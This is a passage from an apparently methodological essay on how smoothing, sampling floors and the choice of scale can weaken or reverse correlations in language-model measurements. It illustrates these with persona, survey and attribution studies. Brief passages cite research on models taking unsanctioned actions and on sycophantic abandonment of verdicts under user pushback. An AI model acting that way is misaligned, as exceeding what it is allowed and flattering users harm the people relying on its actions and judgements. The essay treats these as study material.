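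All these corrections divide the estimated correlation by a positive number, so they can restore the size of a correlation that noise has weakened, but they can't correct a wrong sign.

### A reversal on the log-odds scale

Suppose a researcher trains a model on documents that promote a particular answer to each of many questions. The questions are grouped into exposure levels 1, 2 and 3 by how many documents promote the answer. The researcher draws 100 responses per question before training and 100 after. Each question has two possible answers, so the researcher adds ½ to each answer's count and computes the change in log-odds.

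| Exposure | Probability before | Probability after | True shift in log-odds | Average estimated shift | True shift in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 1.10 | 0.36 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 4.61 | 0.11 | 0.001 |

Across the three exposure levels, the true log-odds shifts rise with exposure (correlation 0.91), but the average estimates fall (correlation almost exactly −1).

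The reversal happens because the promoted answer is usually missing from both samples at the highest exposure. In about 90% of cases, none of the 200 responses contains it. Both log-odds estimates then equal their minimum, ln(0.5/100.5) = −5.30, so the estimated shift is zero. In most of the remaining cases, the answer appears once after training and the estimated shift is 1.11. The average estimated shift over all cases is about 0.11.

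Although the shrinkage weight here is only 1/101, smoothing turns a probability of 0.00001 into about 0.005 on average, an estimate 500 times too high. Even with a smaller constant, α = 0.01, the average estimated shifts would be about 0.65, 1.33 and 0.44, so the highest exposure would still appear to have the weakest effect.

Adding questions makes the problem worse, because the averages then show the wrong trend more consistently. Adding responses per question helps, but slowly. With α = ½ and 1,000 responses in each sample, the average estimates would be about 0.65, 1.1 and 0.85. With 10,000, they would be 0.65, 1.10 and 2.89, which puts them in the right order, though the third is still well below 4.61.

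Researchers who want to estimate very small probabilities look for alternatives to plain sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studied the probability that a random input gives a particular token the largest logit. The probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, too small to estimate well by random sampling on the study's computing budget. One group of methods it tested, *importance sampling*, draws inputs from a different distribution and reweights the results. For a single answer to a fixed prompt, it is simpler to compute the answer's log-probability, if the model's owner makes log-probabilities available.

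The general explanation is *value-dependent measurement error*, an error whose average changes with the variable under study. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through the theory for language models that stand in for survey respondents. If Z is the explanatory variable and ε is the error in the measured outcome, then in a large sample

measured slope = true slope + Cov(Z, ε)/Var(Z).

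In the paper's example, Z is political affiliation, coded 0 or 1. The model's answers are too high by δ/2 for one group and too low by δ/2 for the other. The errors average to zero, but they add δ to the estimated difference between the groups. If the true difference were −0.10 and δ were 0.15, the estimate would be +0.05.

The same formula explains the sign change in the exposure example. The true slope is 1.98 log-odds units per level of exposure. The errors average about 0 at level 1, −0.74 at level 2 and −4.50 at level 3, so their slope is −2.25 and the measured slope is 1.98 − 2.25 = −0.27. On the probability scale with equal smoothing, the error is λ(1/K − p), so its slope is −λ times the true slope. Because λ is less than 1, this error can shrink the measured slope but cannot change its sign.

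A more probable answer has a higher expected count, so its smoothed log-odds are also higher on average. Taking logarithms therefore isn't enough on its own to put two questions in the wrong order. Subtracting two log-odds estimates can, because the floor hides more of the change on some questions than on others. Averages over groups of questions and linear correlations can also change sign when a floor compresses part of the scale.

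### Probability or log-odds

On the probability scale, the true shifts in the exposure example also fall, from 0.15 to 0.004 to 0.001, and their correlation with exposure is −0.87. Sampling estimates this trend correctly because smoothing shrinks all three shifts by the same 1%. Over a million responses, the training adds about 150,000 instances of the promoted answer at level 1 and fewer than 1,000 at level 3. A researcher who wants to know how often users will notice the change should use the probability scale, where the sampled trend is correct, but that trend is wrong about whether more exposure pushed the model's log-odds further.

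Log-odds are a reasonable scale for studying what influences a model. *Propensity Inference* (2026) fits a logistic regression to whether models take unsanctioned actions. On the log-odds scale, increases from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% are about equal, since each roughly doubles the odds. The paper describes this as desirable, and it makes sense for comparing influences across environments with very different base rates. However, going from 1% to 2% adds 10 unsanctioned actions per thousand runs, while going from 33% to 50% adds 170.

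Logistic regression can also be fitted to the individual outcomes, so a count of zero needs no added constant. However, *Propensity Inference* uses a Bayesian version, and when events are very rare, the prior has much the same effect as α.

Peaked distributions are another reason to prefer log-odds. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgements, 59% of the examples had a probability below 0.1 for "acceptable". The study measured changes in the log ratio of acceptance to rejection, on the grounds that changes in probability would be negligible. It computed that ratio from the model's probabilities for eight tokens, so it did not need to smooth counts.

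The choice of scale can reverse a published correlation even when no answers are sampled. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) studied how far models abandon a verdict when a user pushes back. They wrote the model's initial verdict themselves, added a user's objection or a neutral remark, and read the probabilities of the two possible verdict words. For each of 240 questions, they measured the objection's effect relative to the neutral remark. They preferred to measure it in log-odds because, on the probability scale, a question whose verdict almost never or almost always flips looks insensitive to pressure.

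Huang and Cai measured reliability by swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two verdicts and correlating the effects from the two orders across questions. For the moral questions, one version of OLMo-3 7B Instruct had a reliability of −0.13 on the probability scale and 0.81 on the log-odds scale. A likely reason is that the order strongly affected this model's verdicts. The difference between orders in the probability of "wrong" after the neutral remark had a standard deviation of 0.56. For the same question, the probability could therefore be near 0 or 1 in one order, with little room to move, and near the middle of the scale in the other.

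Log-odds were sometimes less stable than probabilities. On factual questions, the reliability for OLMo-3 7B Think was 0.64 on the probability scale and −0.20 on the log-odds scale. The choice of scale changed whether a model passed the reliability test in 7 of 36 cases. It mattered less in the study's main comparison, which ranked earlier versions of a model by how well they predict the final version's effects. The two scales gave almost identical rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

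Extreme probabilities can also exaggerate a trend in log-odds without reversing it. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests models on maths problems in several languages, and accuracy exceeded 90% for a quarter of the combinations of model and language. The study reports an interaction involving model size of −0.265 in log-odds units. When every combination above 90% was removed, the estimate's magnitude fell by about 29%, to −0.188, but it remained negative.

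Raw logits are a poor scale for comparisons of this kind. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed components from language models and measured the damage by the drop in the target token's logit and by the drop in its margin over other tokens. For GPT-2, the two measures gave opposite directions for the effect in up to 45% of cases, compared with 17% for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the margins, so a token's logit can fall while its probability rises.

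Different measures of the distance between distributions can also give opposite results. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared model answers with American survey data, using either the single most likely response or a set of sampled responses. For LLaMA 3 with numeric answers only, sampling reduced the squared difference between the model's and the population's average answers from 0.098 to 0.073, but increased the KL divergence from 1.71 to 2.99. In the other seven combinations of model and prompt, sampling improved both measures.

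A difference in temperature can reverse a comparison even without smoothing or noise. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a prompt raises an answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.60 on one two-answer question and from 0.10 to 0.22 on another. The second shift is larger. At a temperature of 0.5, the first probability rises from 0.50 to 0.69 and the second from 0.01 to 0.07, so the first shift is larger. A researcher who samples at 0.5 and reads log-probabilities at 1 would get opposite results from the two methods. If each answer is a single token, temperature divides all log-odds by the same number, so shifts measured in log-odds have the same order at both temperatures.

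When it isn't clear which scale suits a claim, reporting both is an easy check. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports both when comparing language models with people who fill in the next word of a sentence. On the probability scale, the models gave only about 0.25 to words that three quarters of people chose. The relation between the models' and people's probabilities was clearly positive on the log-odds scale.

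The study adds 10⁻⁶ to each probability before taking log-odds, which has little effect on most of the probabilities a model assigns. But with frequencies calculated from sampled answers, such a small constant would let a single response change the estimate substantially.

### Questions with different numbers of options or responses

Smoothing can put answers in the wrong order on the probability scale too, if questions have different numbers of options. Suppose one question has two options and another has ten, and the answer of interest has a true probability of 0.0001 on the first and 0.001 on the second. With 20 responses to each question, that answer will almost certainly be missing from both samples. Add-one smoothing then estimates its probability as 1/22 = 0.045 on the first question and 1/30 = 0.033 on the second, so the estimate is higher on the question where the answer is ten times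 rarer.

Over many questions, smoothing bias can create or reverse a correlation with anything related to the number of options. Suppose the questions with more options come from surveys about topics that the training data covers well, and that better coverage raises the true probability of the rare answers. If nearly all those answers are missing from the samples, their estimates depend only on the number of options, so they fall as coverage rises.

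Giving both questions the same λ doesn't solve this. With α = 1/K, the imaginary responses add up to one for every question, so λ is 1/21 for both. But smoothing pulls the first estimate towards 1/2 and the second towards 1/10, which gives 0.024 and 0.005, an even larger gap in the wrong direction. The raw frequencies are zero for both questions, so they don't create a false order. A researcher who must smooth can compare only questions with the same number of options or analyse each group separately.

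Discarding invalid responses has a similar effect because it reduces n. Suppose a researcher draws 20 responses to each of two four-option questions, one neutral and one controversial. All 20 responses to the neutral question are valid, but the model refuses the controversial one 12 times, and the researcher drops the refusals, leaving 8. If a particular answer appears in neither sample, add-one smoothing gives it a probability of 1/24 = 0.042 on the neutral question and 1/12 = 0.083 on the controversial one. The estimate for the unseen answer therefore rises with the number of refusals, even if the remaining responses are more one-sided.

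Huang and Cai check their log-probability results against sampled replies, usually with 21 draws. They leave out replies without a readable verdict and require at least 60% to be valid, so as few as 13 of 21 may remain. Because they compare shares of replies without taking logarithms, leaving out invalid replies mainly adds noise on the questions that have more of them.

Arabi and colleagues avoid the problem by treating "invalid" as a separate outcome with a target probability of zero, so the denominator is the same for every question. However, the result then also depends on how often the model's answers are invalid. A model whose answers are in the right proportions will appear far from the target if it often writes extra words around them.

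### Errors shared by both variables

Raw frequencies can reverse the sign of a correlation on the probability scale if the same sample is used to calculate both variables. Suppose a researcher asks whether a prompt has a larger effect on answers that were already common. Across questions, the baseline probability averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The prompt's true effect increases by 0.02 for each 0.1 increase in the baseline, a slope of 0.2.

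The researcher estimates each baseline from 20 responses, then subtracts it from the frequency with the prompt to get the effect. When a baseline estimate is too high by chance, the measured effect is too low by the same amount. The true covariance between baseline and effect is 0.002, and the shared error adds −0.012. The estimated slope is therefore negative, at about −0.45, and the researcher would conclude that the prompt has less effect on common answers.

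The expected slope becomes positive only with more than 120 baseline responses per question. A better design is to draw two baseline samples and use one as the baseline and the other to compute the effect. Their errors are independent, so noise weakens the slope to about 0.09 but does not change its sign. Using exact probabilities eliminates the sampling error.

Some shared errors come from the model and would remain if log-probabilities replaced sampled answers. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) examines personality questionnaires in which some items are reversed, so that agreement indicates less of the trait. A respondent's average score reflects the trait plus a general tendency to agree on the ordinary items, and that tendency minus the trait on the reversed items. The two averages therefore correlate negatively if respondents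 differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in the tendency to agree. Noise from using a limited number of items only moves the correlation towards zero.

The error in a measured distance can also depend on how peaked the distribution is. Suppose a model's answer distribution matches a population's exactly, and we draw 20 responses to each question. If a question's four answers are equally likely, the total variation distance between the sampled distribution and the population's will average about 0.15. If their probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it will average about 0.04. The model would therefore seem to represent people worse on questions where opinion is more divided, although its true distance is zero on every question.

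Arabi and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average distance a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. They call the remainder "excess" total variation. The correction is exact for a model that matches the target but approximate for others, because the noise also depends on the model's own distribution.

### Published comparisons of sampling with log-probabilities

No published study appears to have found a correlation that changed sign when log-probabilities replaced sampled frequencies from the same model. The reversals calculated above are constructed examples, so they show that the sign can change but don't show how often it does. In the closest published comparisons, sampling changed the strength of a result but not its direction.

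*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tested whether generated text alone could replace log-probabilities in identifying the model behind an API. It estimated the probability OLMo-7B gave to the next token in a training text by sampling continuations of the preceding tokens. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual probabilities was 0.71 with one sample, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with sixteen. One sample per text was still useful because the test combined a very large number of texts and needed only their approximate ranking.

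*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compared log-probabilities with sampled answers when measuring whether models believed certain entities were real. Two fixed completions often held little of the total probability, so the study also sampled eight responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.8 and used another model to judge them. Sampling generally made differences in belief look larger. GRAFT, the study's method for transferring beliefs between versions of a model, still outperformed the alternative, NATIVE, but the size of its lead depended on the measurement. For Llama 3.3 70B and fictional entities, the lead was 33.8 percentage points with log-probabilities and 15.8 with sampling.

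The most direct test of small samples comes from psycholinguistics. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, asked why a language model's probabilities predict reading times better than human guesses do. In the *cloze task*, people read the start of a sentence and guess the next word, and the share who give a word is its cloze probability. With only about 40 to 90 responses per word, many words that readers encounter get a count of zero, while GPT-2 gives all of them a positive probability.

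Nair and Oh analysed six sets of reading-time measurements from four datasets. They converted probabilities to *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. On four of the six measures, adding GPT-2's surprisal to cloze surprisal improved predictions, but adding cloze surprisal to GPT-2's gave no significant improvement. They then replaced GPT-2's exact probabilities with estimates from sampled words, drawing as many words as there were human responses. For each estimate, they added one to the count of the actual next word and 200 to the total.

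When GPT-2's probabilities were estimated from sampled responses and smoothed, their fit to reading times fell significantly, and they no longer predicted reading times better than the human responses did. On the Provo eye-tracking data, the human responses now contained information that the sampled version of GPT-2 lacked. The underlying model was the same, so the loss came from sampling and smoothing. With 40 responses, the estimates can't fall below 1/240 or rise above 41/240, which limits surprisal to between 2.5 and 7.9 bits.

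This experiment could show that a relation had weakened, but it wasn't designed to detect a change in its sign. Nair and Oh measured how much each predictor improved a regression's fit, and a positive slope can improve the fit as much as a negative one.

They also report that the choice of smoothing made little difference to the cloze results, but their test could hardly have detected a difference. They varied the number added to the total number of responses from 50 to 2,000 and always added one to the word's count. If every word has the same number of responses, changing the number added to the total only adds a constant to every surprisal and doesn't affect the regression's fit. Varying the number added to the count would have been more informative, because it changes the difference in surprisal between words that nobody guessed and words that one person guessed.

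Nair and Oh cite a scientific conclusion that depended on how predictability was measured. Brothers and Kuperberg had used cloze probabilities to argue that predictability speeds up reading of expected words rather than slowing down reading of unexpected ones. Shain and colleagues reanalysed the same reading times with GPT-2's probabilities and reached a different conclusion. Their reanalysis replaced people's answers with a model's and counts with exact probabilities, so we can't tell from it how much of the change was due to sampling.

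## Attributing an answer to the prompt

The prompt is the easiest source to test, because a researcher can edit it, keep everything else fixed and measure the answers again. But an influential piece of text can appear to have no effect, and the pattern of a prompt's effects can depend on how the researcher calculates them.

### A cautious prompt that seemed to have no effect

Researchers who use language models as stand-ins for people often put a *persona*, a short description of a user, in the prompt and ask the model to choose on that user's behalf. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing one trait in a persona also changes the model's choices on unrelated matters, such as whether it picks a more vivid phone wallpaper for a user who likes risk.

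One part of the study used eight models through their APIs, including GPT-5.5. The baseline persona had five traits, including a preference for low-risk options and care about safety. The researchers then added a clause that made the user risk-seeking, bold or cautious. They asked 16 questions about style and 30 about risk, each offering a plain or safe option and a bolder one. They drew 20 replies per question, with the options in random order, and calculated the raw share that chose the bolder option.

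The risk-seeking clause raised that share on the style questions for all eight models, by 0.43 on average. The bold clause passed the study's test for five models and the cautious clause for none. These results might suggest that caution, unlike a taste for risk, doesn't carry over into style.

The risk questions suggest a different explanation. With the baseline persona alone, every model chose the safe option in every reply. The estimated probability of the bolder option was therefore already zero in all 240 combinations of model and question, so adding the cautious clause could not lower it.

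If a model makes no bold choice in 20 replies to a question, the true probability of one could still be as high as 14%. But each model gave about 600 replies across the 30 questions without a bold choice, which puts the 95% upper bound on the average probability at about 0.5%. The cautious clause could therefore have lowered that average by at most about half a percentage point. The study's test required a shift of at least 5 percentage points, and an option that starts below 5% cannot fall that far.

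Ren and colleagues give a formula for this. If a clause adds η to the log-odds of an option with starting probability p₀, the new probability is p₀e^η/(1 − p₀ + p₀e^η). For pushes of equal size in opposite directions:

| Starting probability | Change for η = +2 | Change for η = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| 0.02 | +0.11 | −0.017 |
| 0.001 | +0.006 | −0.0009 |

From a baseline of 0.02, the upward push looks more than six times as strong as the downward one.

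### Removing the caution from the baseline

To check this explanation, the researchers deleted the two risk-related clauses from the baseline and kept the other three. They tested six open-weight models, whose exact probabilities they could read, on 20 questions about colour. The table gives the average probability of the more vivid option without and with the cautious clause. The log-odds changes are calculated from these averages.

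| Model | Full baseline | Change in log-odds | Risk clauses deleted | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.050 → 0.048 | 0.0 | 0.135 → 0.036 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.036 → 0.036 | 0.0 | 0.247 → 0.033 | −2.3 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.022 → 0.013 | −0.5 | 0.117 → 0.015 | −2.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.025 → 0.025 | 0.0 | 0.480 → 0.025 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.041 → 0.032 | −0.3 | 0.311 → 0.031 | −2.6 |
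| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.087 → 0.067 | −0.3 | 0.315 → 0.056 | −2.0 |

With the shorter baseline, the cautious clause lowered the probability of the vivid option for all six models, by 0.10 to 0.46, so caution does affect colour choices, at least in these models. The risk-seeking clause had a large effect with the shorter baseline too. For four models, its effect didn't differ clearly between the two baselines, and for the other two it was larger with the shorter one. The original baseline had hidden the effect of caution but had not exaggerated the effect of risk-seeking.

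In principle, log-probabilities could have shown movement below the floor in the original 240 cases. Suppose the cautious clause lowered the bold option's probability from 0.001 to 0.0001. Twenty replies would almost certainly contain no bold choice at either probability, but the log-odds would fall by 2.3. The study has no exact probabilities for those cases, so we don't know whether this happened.

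The table suggests that the cautious clause may have had little effect to detect with the full baseline. It moved the log-odds by 0.5 at most, even though the table's probabilities are exact and have no sampling floor. A better explanation than a lack of room on the probability scale is that the full baseline already described a cautious user, so the clause added little. If lack of room were the only problem, the log-odds should have moved about as much with either baseline. However, an average over 20 questions mostly reflects the more probable options, so it could hide larger falls among the rarest. Log-probabilities remove the sampling floor, but here the researchers also had to change the baseline.

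A probability near 0 or 1 can also make a trait seem to have no side effects. When Ren and colleagues gave the user a definite colour preference, changing the risk trait hardly altered the model's colour choices. But the stated preference moved the log-odds by at least 6.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.998. From there, a shift of 3 in the opposite direction would lower the probability only to 0.96, a drop well within the 0.15 that the study allowed for a stable choice. Probabilities alone therefore couldn't show whether the risk trait had stopped mattering, but the log-odds showed that its effect fell from between 2.95 and 9.85 to between 0.09 and 0.72.

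Log-odds are less reliable when they come from counts. In another test, the researchers sampled replies from two API models to see whether an added instruction could cancel a persona's side effects. They counted an instruction as successful if no more than 30% of the shift in log-odds remained, and replaced frequencies of 1 with 1 − 10⁻⁶ to keep the log-odds finite. If the persona raises a frequency from 0.5 to 1 and the instruction brings it back to 0.9, the log-odds rise from 0 to 13.8 and then fall to 2.2. The instruction counts as successful because only 16% of the shift in log-odds remains, although 80% of the change in frequency does. The researchers acknowledge six cases that passed this way, in which the instruction had removed between 15% and 60% of the effect on the probability scale.

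### A log ratio compared with its own denominator

Exact probabilities can also be misleading if the measure doesn't suit the claim. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) followed up a finding by Zur and colleagues that telling a model it loves a number can make certain animal names more probable. Chauhan and Shah read the probabilities of 56 animal names from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with an empty prompt and with "you love" followed by a number. For each animal, they divided the second probability by the first and reported the highest ratio among the numbers they tried. That ratio was above 1 for 52 animals and above 10 for 35.

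They then asked whether the prompt had more effect on rarer names. Regressing the log ratio on the logarithm of the baseline probability gave a slope of −0.545, and the baseline explained 70% of the variance. When they used the absolute change in probability instead, the slope was −0.006, with a confidence interval that included zero, and the baseline explained only 9%. They concluded that the apparent bias towards rare names is an artefact of the log ratio.

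Their argument is that the baseline appears on both sides of the regression. Write x for the logarithm of the baseline probability and y for the logarithm of the probability with the prompt. The log ratio is y − x, and its slope on x is

Cov(y − x, x)/Var(x) = Cov(y, x)/Var(x) − 1 = b − 1,

where b is the slope of y on x. If the baseline has no relation to the probability with the prompt, b is 0 and the log ratio has a slope of −1. The slope is negative whenever b is below 1. Unlike the negative slope from a shared sample in the previous section, this one doesn't come from sampling error, so exact probabilities don't remove it.

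However, the pattern can still be informative despite the algebra. A slope of −0.545 means that b is 0.455, so a name ten times as probable as another with the empty prompt was typically about three times as probable with the number prompt. The published figures also imply that the baseline explains about 62% of the variance in y.

A negative slope could also be ordinary regression to the mean, since any two prompts that give equally spread but imperfectly correlated log-probabilities will produce one. But the same figures imply that the standard deviation of the log-probabilities was about 42% smaller with the number prompt. The prompt therefore brought the names' probabilities closer together in relative terms, though choosing the best number for each animal may have contributed.

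Chauhan and Shah give the main argument for the log ratio. If a prompt adds the same amount to every animal's logit, it multiplies all their small probabilities by about the same factor. The log ratio is then constant and its slope is zero, so a negative slope means that the prompt added more to the logits of rare names than to those of common ones.

The absolute change has a different weakness because it makes almost any effect on a rare name look negligible. Suppose a prompt raises one name's probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, a factor of 100, and another's from 0.001 to 0.002, a factor of 2. The slope against the log baseline is −0.57 for the log ratio and +0.0003 for the absolute change. The absolute change can therefore have a slope near zero even when the prompt has a strong relative bias towards rare names. The published slopes of −0.545 and −0.006 are also in different units, so we can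 conclude little from the gap between them.

As with probabilities and log-odds, the right measure depends on whether the claim is about how often the names appear or how strongly the prompt affects them. A researcher who uses the log ratio should also say what slope to expect if there is no bias. Reporting b avoids the shared term. A value of 0 means the baseline no longer matters, and 1 means the prompt multiplies every probability by the same factor, apart from variation unrelated to the baseline.

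Neither measure shows that the number caused the change. An empty prompt differs from "you love 087" in every word, so the ratio reflects the whole sentence. Comparing different numbers in the same sentence would isolate the number's effect. Chauhan and Shah also suggest a control without the word "love", such as "the number is n". Reporting only the highest of several ratios for each animal also makes a value above 1 more likely.

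The paper gives a more conservative count of 41 animals whose absolute change was positive, compared with 52 whose ratio exceeded 1. These counts should be equal, because a ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the difference is positive, so the two calculations must have differed in something other than the measure.

### Removing part of a prompt and counting changed answers

A more direct way to attribute an answer is to delete part of the prompt and see whether the answer changes. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) did this in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* to check whether models can predict their own behaviour. They divided a prompt into three components, removed each in turn, sampled five responses to each version and counted the changed answers. They used the component whose removal changed the most answers as the correct label.

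One prompt asked Claude Opus 4.7 how many hours two people would need to finish a 360-piece puzzle if one placed four pieces a minute and the other placed two. It also told the model to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. All five responses to the full prompt gave the correct answer, 1, despite this instruction.

| Component removed | Five answers | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle size and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 of 5 |
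| Request for the answer in hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 5 of 5 |
| Instruction to give a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 of 5 |

The request for hours became the correct label, although the model's own explanation was the instruction to give a smaller number. Five changes out of five are good evidence of a large effect, because the true rate of change is then at least 55% with 95% confidence.

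Five samples are much less informative about smaller effects. If removing a component changes the answer 20% of the time, the chance of seeing no change in five samples is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If it changes the answer 10% of the time, that chance is 59%. In the 20% case, it would take 14 samples to bring the chance of seeing no change below 5%. The zero in the last row is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%.

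The ranking of components is also uncertain. Suppose removing one component changes the answer 40% of the time and removing another changes it 20% of the time. With five samples each, removing the first will produce more changes in 64% of experiments, the two will tie in 21%, and removing the second will produce more in 14%. If the full prompt doesn't always produce the same answer, removing irrelevant text will also sometimes change the answer by chance.

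Without the puzzle's size and speeds, the model had nothing to calculate, but it usually guessed 1 hour, which happened to match the original answer. Counting matching answers therefore makes the size and speeds look nearly irrelevant, even though the original calculation depended on them, and taking more samples wouldn't fix this.

Another of the benchmark's tasks compares only the most common answer before and after an edit. In one example, two of five programs used an explicit loop before the edit and all five did afterwards, so the correct label was "changed". If the true rate before the edit was 40%, at least three programs in a fresh set of five would use a loop 32% of the time, which would make the label "unchanged".

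Zeng and colleagues report that the number of samples per prompt had little effect on the overall score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This supports the benchmark's averages, but an average can be stable even if many individual labels would change when the benchmark is run again.

### Scoring the response by its log-probability

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid sampling error by measuring how much each prompt token changes the probability of a fixed response. Their score is

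ln [ P(response, given the full prompt) / P(response, given the prompt with that token unknown) ].

The denominator is the weighted average of the response's probability when each token in the vocabulary is tried as a replacement, with each weight equal to that token's probability given the rest of the prompt. The score is positive if the actual token made the response more likely than replacements would on average, and negative if it made the response less likely.

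The method can reveal problems with a prompt's wording. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a muddled response to a question that began with the label "Passage", and the second half of that word had a negative score. The model assigned a higher probability to an ending that would have made the label resemble "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the response became more coherent.

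If an edit lowers a response's probability from 1 to 0.8, the log ratio is always 0.22, whereas five samples would show no change a third of the time. But a log-probability score can be small even when an edit has a large effect on the other answers. If an edit lowers the probability of the main answer from 0.999 to 0.99, the score is only 0.009, even though all other answers together have become ten times as likely and the log-odds have changed by 2.3.

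The score is also capped for predictable tokens because the average in its denominator includes the actual token. If that token has weight w, the denominator is at least w times the numerator, so the score can't exceed ln(1/w). For w = 0.95, the maximum is about 0.05, even if any other token would have made the response impossible. Shilpika and colleagues found that tokens with scores near zero were mostly easy to guess from their context. Part of that relation comes from the formula, much as part of the slope did for the log ratio of animal names.

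The score also applies to one exact wording, so an edit that makes the model write "It was launched in 1997" instead of "1997" can produce a high score without changing the answer. Small changes add up in long responses. If ten tokens each become 10% less probable, the response becomes almost three times less probable. Counting answers avoids this problem because it groups different wordings of the same answer.

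To check their scores, the researchers replaced each prompt token with likely alternatives and counted how often the original response reappeared. Replacing a high-scoring token made the original response reappear less often, so the two methods broadly agreed. The evidence is limited to seven prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. The counts also required an exact match, so they treated a new wording as a new response, as the scores do.

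### Two parts of a prompt with the same effect

Both procedures change one part of the prompt at a time, so they can miss a part's effect when another part has the same effect. In the persona study, Gemma-2-27B gave the vivid colour a probability of 0.025 when the prompt contained the baseline's risk clauses, the cautious clause or both, and 0.480 when it contained neither.

When either of two pieces of text in a prompt is enough to produce the same answer, a researcher who deletes only one will find no change, whether by counting sampled answers or by reading exact probabilities. The researcher could wrongly conclude that neither piece influenced the answer. Deleting both reveals the effect, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly, from seven for three components to 1,023 for ten.

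## Attributing survey opinions to a country or group

Researchers compare a model's answer distributions with a group's survey answers to test two kinds of claim. One is that the model's ordinary answers resemble those of a group, such as Germans or American liberals. The other is that the model can reproduce a group's answers when the prompt names the group.

### Scoring a model against a survey

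In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues set out a procedure that many later studies adapted. They collected 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research polls of Americans into a dataset called OpinionQA, and tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they took the probability of each option letter as the model's first token and rescaled these probabilities to sum to one. They left out the "Refused" option and compared refusal rates separately. The human distributions were the shares of respondents who chose each option, overall and within 60 demographic groups.

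The APIs returned only the most likely tokens, up to 100 from OpenAI and ten from AI21. If an option letter was missing, the researchers gave it either the probability left over after adding up the returned tokens or the probability of the least likely returned token, whichever was smaller. The missing letter's true probability can't exceed either number, so the assigned value is an upper bound.

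The *alignment score* for a question measures how close two answer distributions are, using the *Wasserstein distance* between them. This distance is the smallest possible total, over all the probability moved to turn one distribution into the other, of the amount moved times the number of steps it moves along the scale. Total variation, another distance, ignores the order of the options. If everyone answers "a great deal", it treats a model that always answers "a fair amount" as no closer than one that always answers "not at all". On an ordered scale, the Wasserstein distance equals the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' cumulative probabilities. The alignment score is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to its maximum, which is N − 1 for N options.

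Suppose a population's shares on a four-option question are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05:

| Model's answer distribution | Wasserstein distance | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30, 0.35, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

In the first row, the model's cumulative probabilities are 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and the population's are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95, so the gaps are 0.47, 0.18 and 0.04. The third distribution scores best even though its most likely answer differs from the population's. With raw counts from 20 responses, the first model's score would still average about 0.77, but add-one smoothing would flatten the distribution and raise the score to about 0.85.

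The upper bound for missing letters matters much less. If B, C and D were all missing and each received 0.002, the alignment score would change by at most 0.004. The bound could still be off by a factor of a thousand, which is a large error on a log scale, so it suits this metric better than KL divergence or log-odds.

Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model tuned on human feedback, aligned better with liberals (0.72) than with very conservative people (0.66). But ada, the smallest model they tested, had no such tuning and scored higher than text-davinci-003 with every ideological group (0.79 to 0.82). Ada's higher scores probably have more to do with the shape of the distributions than with politics, because text-davinci-003 tended to put almost all its probability on one answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

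Comparing groups for a single model avoids only part of this problem, because a model with a peaked answer distribution will tend to look closer to nearly unanimous groups, and one with a flat distribution closer to divided groups.

### One model with two nearest countries

Libovický asked four models 143 questions from the World Values Survey, including the one about the importance of family. The models were LLaMA 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5, each with seven to nine billion parameters. The prompts were in English, German or Czech. The human answers came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China.

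Some prompts asked for only a number, and others asked for step-by-step reasoning before the number. Each run went through the whole questionnaire in one conversation, and Libovický treated a run as one respondent. Some runs used *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable next token, so every run gives the same answers. Others used sampling, at a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.9.

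One of the study's measures is the *mean squared difference*. It rescales answers to run from 0 to 1, squares the gap between the model's average answer and a country's, and averages over questions. These are the results for Mistral with English prompts and reasoning:

| Decoding | USA | UK | Czechia | Germany | Iran | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.188 | 0.181 | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.156 | 0.152 |
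| Sampled | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.048 |

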